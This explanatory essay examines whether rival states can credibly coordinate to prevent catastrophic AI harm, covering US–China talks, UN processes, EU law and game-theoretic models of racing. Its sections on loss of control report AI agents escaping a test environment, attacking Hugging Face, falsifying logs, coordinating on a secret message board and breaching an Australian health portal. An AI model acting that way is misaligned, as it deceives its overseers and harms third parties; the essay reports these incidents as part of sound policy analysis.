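# Whether states can credibly coordinate to prevent catastrophic AI harm, and what failure would mean for the consent of the governed

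## What is being asked, and what makes a promise between states credible?

Catastrophic AI harm means mass casualties caused by deliberate misuse of AI systems, loss of control over them, or a war that AI sets off or makes worse. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable systems, so proposals to prevent such harm tend to involve an agreement between governments. This raises a question in international relations about whether rival states, with no authority above them, can make and keep such an agreement. It also raises a question in political philosophy about what happens to a government's claim to rule with the consent of its people if states cannot agree, or could but don't.

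Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, but since September 2026 the US government has also used the word for advanced AI in general. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, now says that super intelligence is "commonly referred to as artificial intelligence". The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between Washington and Beijing, including its planned channel for reporting dangerous incidents, covers systems that already exist. In arguments about catastrophe, the word mostly has its older, narrower meaning.

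### Three routes to catastrophe

Misuse is the easiest route to picture. In August 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, warned as a precaution that its model GPT-5 might give novices the extra help they needed to create known biological or chemical threats. No attack had prompted the warning. OpenAI added safeguards, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found several ways around them. This account comes from EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release for an Australian report that favoured more regulation, but the warning was OpenAI's own.

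People could also lose control of a system that nobody meant to misuse. In July 2026 OpenAI gave models including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype a test of their maximum hacking ability, according to Australia's electronic intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). The models ran as agents, which can carry out long tasks using software tools with little supervision. They left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform AI researchers use to share their work. OpenAI (2026) published a notice of the incident on 21 July. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that there were nearly 700 agents and that they falsified logs to conceal their activity. OpenAI then asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine one week of events. Their 91-page analysis focused on the secret message board the agents used to work together, according to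 Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

A break-in at one company is far less serious than global dominance, but the worry is about the same behaviour in a much more capable system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a superintelligence outside human control might gain the global dominance that some country had hoped to win by building it.

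As a precedent for the war route, Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand", a Cold War system built to launch a retaliatory nuclear strike with very little human involvement if an attack had destroyed the country's leadership. Several governments have given assurances about keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, but a nuclear state that is losing ground might still be tempted to hand the launch decision to AI. AI capability is also harder to measure than the number of planes and missiles, so two sides could each enter a war expecting to win.

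Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is, and often they disagree more about the premises than the odds. Rendall and colleagues cite the philosopher David Thorstad, who disputes that AI systems would improve themselves in a sudden leap to superintelligence. Without that leap, people would have more time to notice a loss of control and correct it. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make states quick to fire.

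The Australian report surveyed 64 specialists about misuse. Overall, they judged that, without effective regulation, bad actors using AI to gain dangerous capabilities would kill 200 to 1,000 Australians a year or cause $2 billion to $20 billion of damage. The next category up, which the report called "catastrophic", was chosen by 42%. Respondents could choose that category based on financial damage alone, and people who agree to stress-test AI laws are not a random sample.

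### Why one country's rules may not be enough

In 2026, Australia learned how little a government may know about the systems a foreign company is testing. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the events using emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Before dawn on 19 June, Australian time (most press accounts give 18 June), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. Without an account or password, it found a way to make the server carry out instructions through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and wrote a small test file to the server.

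The Australian government did not notice the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said investigators would look into why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, but the company did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, 83 days after the event. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI explained its delay by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

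Neither incident caused anything close to mass casualties. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The Medicare case did expose a problem of jurisdiction. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, complained of the lack of federal oversight of AI models in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. In November Albanese announced a regulator that would impose security standards and rapid incident reporting, backed by financial penalties, on every frontier company wanting to operate in the country. Even then, it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator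 after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Control over market access gives Australia real leverage, but only over companies that want Australian customers, and it gives an Australian inspector no right to enter a laboratory in California.

A US law requiring tighter test environments might have prevented both incidents without any treaty, so domestic law seems a reasonable answer to accidents of this size. It is a weaker answer when safety measures slow development. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that a state which slows its own AI development risks falling behind its rivals, and he concludes that almost any lasting restraint requires international checks. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, but his argument also covers milder rules, such as requiring particular safety techniques in training. He grants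 that governments could do without most of the checks he describes if they were willing to accept much less assurance and rely on legal liability or companies' own reports.

### What states would be promising

That machinery starts with compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems, because inspectors can count chips but not ideas. Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 AI chip. A newer chip with twice the capacity counts as two.

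Training is how a model learns from data. By Barnett's figures, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while only a few can run the finished model. He would therefore restrict training. A training threshold is an amount of computation above which a treaty would forbid or supervise the training of an AI system. In Barnett's version, states would forbid training above the threshold, move every large cluster of chips into monitored data centres, and track chip production so that new chips went only to those centres.

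Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping the rules, for example through inspections or monitoring devices on the chips. Its main purpose is to catch a breakout, which is a secret or sudden advance that violates the agreement and is made to gain a lead before others can respond. The response window is the time a state has to discover and answer a breakout before losing its position.

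With AI this window may close early, because a trained model is software. The weights of the leading open models (the numbers that training produces and the model runs on) take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Barnett thinks that even if every copy of a model were deleted, it could be infeasible to prove this to a rival. Inspectors who arrive after training ends may therefore be too late to prevent anything.

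### When others can believe the promise

Suppose a government promises today not to train above the threshold next year. The promise is easy to make now, but by next year the government may have a large enough cluster to break it, and may believe that it is four months away from a decisive lead. A credible commitment is a promise that others can believe because the promiser will still have reason to keep it when the time comes. Sincerity on the day of signing isn't enough, partly because a different government may be in office by then.

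Within a country, two companies that distrust each other can still sign a contract because a court can make the one that breaks it pay. No comparable authority can compel the great powers. The UN Security Council can order sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto them. An agreement between the two therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each keeps it out of its own interest.

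A credible agreement between states needs three things. Each party must prefer it to whatever it would face without one. Cheating must be likely to come to light while there is still time to respond. And the response must be one that the other parties would carry out, because nobody may believe a state that threatens something ruinous to itself.

A little arithmetic shows how closely detection and response depend on each other. Let *G* be what a state gains from a breakout that goes unanswered, and *L* what it loses if the others respond, both measured against keeping the agreement. Let *p* be the chance that the others detect the breakout in time, and *q* the chance that they then act. Keeping the agreement is the better bet when

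*pq* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the gain is 10 and the loss is 5, *pq* has to exceed two thirds. An 80% chance of detection with an 80% chance of response gives 64%, which falls just short. Perfect detection with a 60% chance of response also fails, so adding inspectors can't make up for a threat that isn't credible enough. No government can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula does show how fear of the technology could help. A state that expects to lose control of whatever it builds in secret has less to gain by cheating. If that expectation cuts the gain from 10 to 1, *pq* only has to exceed one sixth.

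### Two kinds of consent

International lawyers and political philosophers mean different things by consent. State consent is the rule of international law that a treaty binds only the states that accept it. A treaty between the United States and China would not bind France unless France joined. Consent of the governed is the doctrine that a government may rule only with the agreement of those it rules. Its famous wording comes from the American Declaration of Independence of 1776. State consent need not reflect what a state's people want, since a dictator can accept a treaty his subjects have never heard of, and an elected government can refuse one that most of its voters want.

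Legitimacy is a government's right to rule, as distinct from its power to do so. Political obligation is a citizen's moral duty to obey the state's laws. Many philosophers think the right and the duty go together, but one might weaken without the other. For example, a government that acknowledged a danger but never tried to negotiate over it could lose some of its right to rule, yet its citizens might still have a duty to pay their taxes if they owe them partly to each other.

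Protection from violent death is among the oldest justifications for the state, and Thomas Hobbes rested much of his case for obedience on it in 1651. If governments cannot make credible promises to one another about AI, each may be unable to provide the protection that was supposed to justify its power. But it matters why the promise failed. A government whose rival refused all inspection is in a different moral position from one that never proposed any, even if their citizens face the same danger.

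## What have governments agreed on so far?

As of early December 2026, no known agreement between governments limits how capable an AI system anyone may build. Governments have agreed to keep talking about AI, and the United States and China plan to warn each other about serious incidents. The US government says that both countries want humans involved in military decisions. The table sorts the main commitments by strength.

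| Strength | What it asks for | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | Meeting and exchanging views | Geneva talks (2024); US–China dialogue, UN Security Council briefing and autonomous weapons talks (2026) |
| Voluntary pledge | Keeping a promise that has no legal force | US–China understandings on nuclear weapons (2024) and military AI (2026); company pledges in Seoul (2024) and at the White House (2026) |
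| Notification duty | Reporting certain events | The EU's AI Act, for companies; the US–China incident channel might become one |
| Binding limit | Obeying a legal restriction | The AI Act and the Council of Europe convention, for some uses of AI |
| Verified limit | Obeying a restriction that others can check | Nothing between rival states |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Chinese delegates treated the fear of runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to US export controls, which Beijing sees as a way to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap when Washington proposes to restrict any capability.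 The article names only American officials, so a Chinese participant might remember the meeting differently.

In public, the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese added "in-depth" and "professional". The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. A 2025 report from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, later described the results as modest (*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*).

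Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping got further that November in Lima, Peru. The Los Angeles Times describes their understanding as a deal to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders. According to the White House's narrower summary at the time, the two leaders affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That wording would still allow AI to analyse radar data or suggest targets, as long as a person decided whether to launch.

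Neither side can check whether the other is keeping this promise. It may still be credible, because a leader in peacetime has little reason to let a machine decide whether to launch. The temptation would come in a war that was going badly, when no inspections or penalties would hold either side to the promise.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks but found little interest. Interest grew in spring 2026, when Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. After President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, China confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). Both governments worried about terrorists and criminal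 gangs misusing the technology.

They put this in writing when Xi visited Washington in September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight. The item creates a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and commits both sides to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The American text, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical, but it uses "SI" instead of "AI" and schedules the next exchange "by" November rather than in November.

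The United States and China don't quite agree on what to call the subject. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints a White House claim that the two countries' leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese list has no such item.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear how serious an event must be to count, or what each side would tell the other. The texts also leave out who would staff the channel, how fast the receiving side must answer, and what happens after an alert. The governments agreed to have a channel but did not commit to using it, so the agreement does not create a duty to notify.

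Even if the channel had existed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the US government might have considered the attack a domestic matter because both companies are American. China could reasonably have disagreed, since Chinese developers publish models on Hugging Face. A full report would also have shown a rival what an unreleased American model could do. And the US government can only pass on what it knows. OpenAI took 83 days to email Australia about the Medicare breach, and a hotline between governments wouldn't have shortened that delay.

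US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was a little more specific in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could be useful even between rivals, because a government can describe many safety tests without handing over the model. But Bessent was expressing a hope, and he still described the alert channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

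The Chinese and American militaries are separately working on crisis communication. In September they agreed to conclude a memorandum on it "as soon as possible", and a working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The report doesn't mention AI, but the memorandum might still help prevent AI from causing a catastrophic war, since a clash set off by an AI system could look like any other clash in its first hour.

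### One sentence from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, covers the interview.

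A rule that humans must take part in any military decision would prohibit a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, while a rule that covers only major actions would probably allow it. The word "involved" is also vague. It could describe a commander who spends an hour weighing the evidence or an officer who approves a hundred targets from a list without looking at them.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, also warned that without clear limits on which decisions are reserved for humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. His comments appear in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, which also reported that no written statement after the talks included the agreement.

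Beijing's account is quite different. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for communication and coordination on safety risks so that AI "always remains under human control", but he does not mention weapons or military decisions. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations", but the White House did not answer a request for more detail (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

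Bessent's account is plausible, since it fits both the 2024 understanding and Xi's remark about human control. But the promise is weak because only one side has announced it, and Beijing could deny it without contradicting anything it has published.

By 28 November, neither government had explained how the arrangement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Coverage of the summit also doesn't make clear whether the dialogue held its promised November session or whether the leaders' own conversation counted as one. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

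### The United Nations

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The paper also describes the Security Council's meeting on 23 September, the Council's first specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI.

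France held the Security Council's presidency and called the meeting. It argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to get, which would bring the technology within the Council's remit. Within that remit, the Council can impose obligations on every UN member, though the United States and China can each veto them. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The meeting was a briefing, a format for speeches rather than decisions.

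Diplomats have spent much longer on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. Talks began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly inhumane weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start by 2026. Before a week-long conference in Geneva that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening these negotiations.

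The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to make it binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, had weakened the text. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the result a "significant achievement". Even the treaty that campaigners wanted would cover only weapons, so it would not stop a company from training frontier models.

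In late November, the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft backs the UN as a forum for governments to discuss how civilian AI might help poorer countries develop. It also covers support for two UN projects, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026).

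The EU objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process before talks on substance had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. The 79 to 57 vote therefore doesn't show how many governments support AI safety. Even if the full Assembly adopts the draft, it will be a recommendation about who should host the discussion.

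### Binding law and company promises

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a convention on AI that binds the countries that ratify it. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, then under Biden, signed it in September 2024. Its parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider whether to ban certain uses. The convention does not cover national defence, and it lets parties exempt activities that protect national security. A government racing a rival would most want to avoid restrictions in those areas. The convention also sets no limit on training AI.

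Under the EU's AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The company must then assess and reduce the model's most serious risks. Crossing the threshold brings supervision by a regulator, but the law doesn't limit how often a company may cross it. The law also has little power over a company that doesn't offer its best models to European customers.

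The promise that sounds most like a limit on development came from companies. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them, including OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI, pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below set thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody can force it to stop developing or deploying a model that exceeds them.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary too. Trump signed it with the heads of six technology companies, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Employees of AI companies have also signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", one of several appeals from inside the industry, but it does not bind any government.

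### What governments want

European governments are the most comfortable with binding rules. France wants the Security Council to treat frontier AI as a security matter, and three of the seven countries that asked for negotiations on autonomous weapons belong to the EU. European governments also protect existing procedures, which helps explain why the EU voted against a UN text on AI governance even though it enforces the strictest AI law of any major economy.

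Many governments in the mostly poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America see AI primarily as a tool for development. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped negotiate the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that developing countries had asked whether "safety" was a way of denying them the technology. Some feared an agreement like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five states may have nuclear weapons and all others are expected to forgo them.

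Dwan now sees more agreement that governments need to discuss risk, but developing countries don't vote as a bloc. In the Second Committee, Cuba argued that developing countries needed a meaningful role in writing the rules. Mexico voted for the draft but wanted respect for the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly.

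China appeals to the same concerns. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 states that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back. In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). The article also describes Chinese commentators who think Washington asked for talks because it fears falling behind.

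It is harder to judge how seriously Beijing takes the risk of losing control of AI. Sullivan thinks Chinese officials found the idea abstract because their policy concentrates on using AI across the economy. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China is so uninterested in developing the most advanced AI. He told the Los Angeles Times that China is behind because it lacks computing power, and that leading Chinese developers openly say so. If he is right, Beijing could welcome a limit on training because it would hold back the United States, or could see it as an American attempt to keep China behind permanently.

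The Trump administration accepts narrow arrangements with Beijing but rejects anything resembling a world regulator. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". He has also said he is open to reasonable rules, though "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd quoted him. Bessent sees no conflict between racing China and keeping humans in military decisions. He thinks American laboratories have to stay ahead because their models are the best defence against dangerous Chinese ones. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

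## Why would states that fear the same catastrophe still race?

A government can fear a technology and still want to build it first. Whether it races depends largely on what it expects the other side to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, has two standard models of this one, and an agreement on AI looks much easier to reach in one model than in the other.

### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

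Suppose two states must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows one state's payoffs, using invented numbers. Its rival faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

These payoffs make the game a stag hunt. The name comes from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Both states like joint restraint best, but a state that holds back alone gets nothing.

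Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. On average, holding back is then worth 4*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2. Holding back is therefore better only when *p* is above 2/3. A state that thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold back should race, even though it would prefer that neither did.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each state now does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (5 rather than 4) or races too (2 rather than 0). Trust doesn't help, because a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would still race. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Reassurance might save an agreement in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the states need a penalty that makes racing alone less attractive.

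Repetition can give states a reason to cooperate. Suppose they face the same choice every year, and one violation ends cooperation for good. Compared with keeping the deal, a state that cheats gains 1 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. It is then better off keeping the deal if it values next year's payoff at more than a third of this year's. Political scientists call this influence of future dealings the shadow of the future. Repetition deters cheating only if the victim can still retaliate the next year.

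### How defence looks from the other side

Jervis (1978) used both games in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* to explain why states that want peace may still arm against each other. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that could do that could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies.

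Bessent's case for American models as a defence has the same problem, because a model that can find weak points in American computer systems can probably find them in Chinese ones too.

For Jervis, the dilemma depends most on how badly a state fares if it holds back alone, the 0 in the table. A state that could survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence. Americans argued over this before they built the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. If the payoff for holding back alone rises from 0 to 1.5, a state needs only a 1/3 chance that its rival will hold back, down from 2/3, to do the same. Better cyber defences and nuclear forces that can survive a first strike might therefore make an AI agreement easier, even though neither limits AI.

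States can also overlook joint restraint altogether. A 1903 British army memo on railway building near the border between Persia and Afghanistan discussed what would happen if Britain built, if Russia built, and if both did. As Jervis points out, it never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

### When power is about to shift

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) used the example of two gunslingers to show how two states can fail to keep a deal that both prefer to war, even when each understands the other's motives perfectly. Each gunslinger would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. They could agree to leave each other alone, but neither can trust the other to keep the agreement. Repeated dealings do little to help, because the victim of a successful betrayal is dead and cannot carry out a threat to retaliate.

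He found a similar problem when one state is about to grow much stronger. Suppose the rising state has a 50% chance of winning a war this year and a 90% chance from next year on. What the states are disputing is worth 1 a year, and both value each year at 90% of the year before, so holding it forever from this year is worth 10. The winner of a war takes all of it from then on, and the declining state loses 1 by fighting.

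If the declining state fights now, it expects half of 10, minus 1, which is 4. If it waits, it can get at most 1, by receiving everything this year and nothing afterward. From next year, a war would bring it only a tenth of 10, minus 1, which is 0, so the rising state could demand everything. The rising state could avoid the war by promising to stay generous, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger. In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it expects no invasion.

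*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces several routes to war to one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power that makes promises about the future unbelievable. Tingley, studying the same problem, found that the more a declining state values the future, the more reason it has to fight.

Superintelligence might cause the largest and fastest shift in power yet. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before any state builds it. Rendall and colleagues are less sure. Leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction won't start a war over it, and a strike on data centres might not end a rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China attacking another nuclear power to stop work that looks harmless. Still, the United States risked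 nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if it saw its rival's systems rapidly improving themselves.

A failed treaty seems more likely than a war over data centres. The leading country can't easily promise not to use its lead, and the country that is behind may refuse a freeze that would make that lead permanent.

### Whether more information helps

Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states know things about themselves that they can't safely share. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had about a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese could have tried to correct the Russian estimate, but the Russians had no reason to believe them, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled the plan. A government with a powerful unreleased AI model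 would have the same difficulty.

In a stag hunt, greater openness may prevent a race, because each side is hoping for proof that the other has held back. But openness can also make conflict or racing more likely. Powell notes that Britain was deeply uncertain about Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s, and became more willing to fight as it learned what they were. In a model of an AI race that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, teams can gain speed by skimping on safety, and the danger rises as they learn more about each other's capabilities. A developer that knows its rival is just behind has a strong reason to skimp. Sharing information about whether a rival is keeping an agreement therefore seems safer than sharing how close it is to winning, although inspectors may find it hard to check compliance without also seeing the rival's progress.

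### Haggling over terms

States also have to agree on terms before they can enforce them. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), a later paper by Fearon, modelled cooperation in two stages, in which states bargain over a deal and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma to keep it. Giving more weight to future payoffs helps states keep a deal, but it can also make the deal harder to reach. If a deal will last for decades, small differences in its terms are worth a lot, so each side may hold out for a better offer.

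Talks over a training threshold would be prone to this kind of delay. A threshold set at the level of today's best American systems could preserve the American lead, while a higher one would give China room to catch up. Both governments could sincerely want a limit and still spend two years arguing over the number while the systems they were worried about kept improving.

Scholars have long disagreed about how much states care about relative gains, meaning how much a state gains compared with its rival. Realists argued in the 1980s that a state may reject a deal that benefits it if the deal benefits a rival more, because the rival could turn the extra benefit into power. Their critics replied that governments mostly care about their own gains, except where a rival might really use force.

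Suppose a state in the stag hunt subtracts a fraction *k* of its rival's payoff from its own. Joint restraint is now worth 4 − 4*k*, while racing alone is still worth 3, because the rival gets 0. Once *k* is above 1/4, racing alone is better, and the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma. So a state can spoil the agreement without hating its rival, as long as it minds the rival's success more than a quarter as much as it values its own.

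The fraction probably varies with the subject. Neither Washington nor Beijing loses much if the other gets better at keeping AI away from terrorists, which may be why they found it easier to start with that issue. A limit on frontier training, by contrast, would directly affect military power.

### What would count against each school

Realists think that states, with no government above them, must protect their own security and watch relative power closely. The record so far fits this view. Neither side gave up much power in the agreements of 2024 and 2026, and the United States went on restricting chips. The view would be hard to defend if the leading country accepted limits on its own AI training, with inspections, while it was ahead and expected to stay ahead. A realist could still answer that the country was protecting its survival, so the evidence against realism would be stronger if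 the country's leaders didn't believe they were likely to lose control of AI.

Institutionalists accept that states are self-interested but think rules and organisations can change what is in a state's interest. Jervis supports this view, arguing that inspection can ease the security dilemma by giving early warning, and that states can break one large exchange into many small ones so that a single betrayal does little harm. Washington and Beijing could start by exchanging test methods, then report incidents, and only then allow inspections. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The institutionalist view would be weakened if both governments reported honestly through an AI channel for years, yet neither trusted the other more or slowed down at all. A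 channel that nobody used would be much weaker evidence against it.

Constructivists say that states learn whom to fear and that shared ideas shape how they see their interests. After Hitler's rise, for example, Britain and France each felt safer when the other rearmed. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, says US-associated actors "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the narrative that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. If he is right, changing that narrative might do more good than another inspection scheme. But if close allies began hiding frontier projects from one another because each feared that the winner would dominate, that would show friendship matters less than constructivists expect.

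### Is the race self-defeating?

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to reach human-level AI before anyone else. The usual argument for racing is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that rivals know this. Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions in *The Manhattan Trap* but argue that these assumptions make racing a bad idea.

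If the prize is that large, a rival that sees another state pursuing it has reason to attack before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only a few ways to avoid this. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The project might stay secret, but data centres of that size are hard to hide. Or the rival might hold off because it thinks it can win, but then the race is so close that neither side has time for safety.

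A decisive lead also requires AI to improve faster than anyone else can copy it. At that pace, engineers would have the least time to work out how to control the system when it was becoming most dangerous. If they did control it, the few people in charge would have a decisive advantage over their own country as well, so an American project meant to protect democracy from China could destroy democracy in the United States.

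Katzke and Futerman conclude that racing alone is worse than joint restraint, and that the game is a stag hunt (they call it a trust dilemma). Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for restraint alone. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They infer that coordination could work with far from perfect verification and hardly any enforcement.

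The bar is that low largely because the last two payoffs are only one point apart. If holding back alone were worth −20 instead of 0, the bar would rise from 11% to 72%. A joint race might also end in defeat, so the true gap could be smaller than in this example, but a government that fears for its survival won't treat it as only one point.

They also assume that states mainly want to survive. But Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A government with that aim might prefer winning the race to joint restraint, which would put it back in the prisoner's dilemma.

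The argument is weakest where states believe superintelligence would be valuable and doubt that it is dangerous. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States is on the verge of building superintelligence and is 90% confident that it can control it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, an outcome it considers as disastrous as losing control. Racing therefore carries a 10% risk and holding back a 20% risk, so the United States races. An agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence to 5% would reverse the decision. But if American officials put their own risk of losing control at 1%, the agreement would have to cut China's chance to below 1%, and it is hard to see how any inspectors could promise that.

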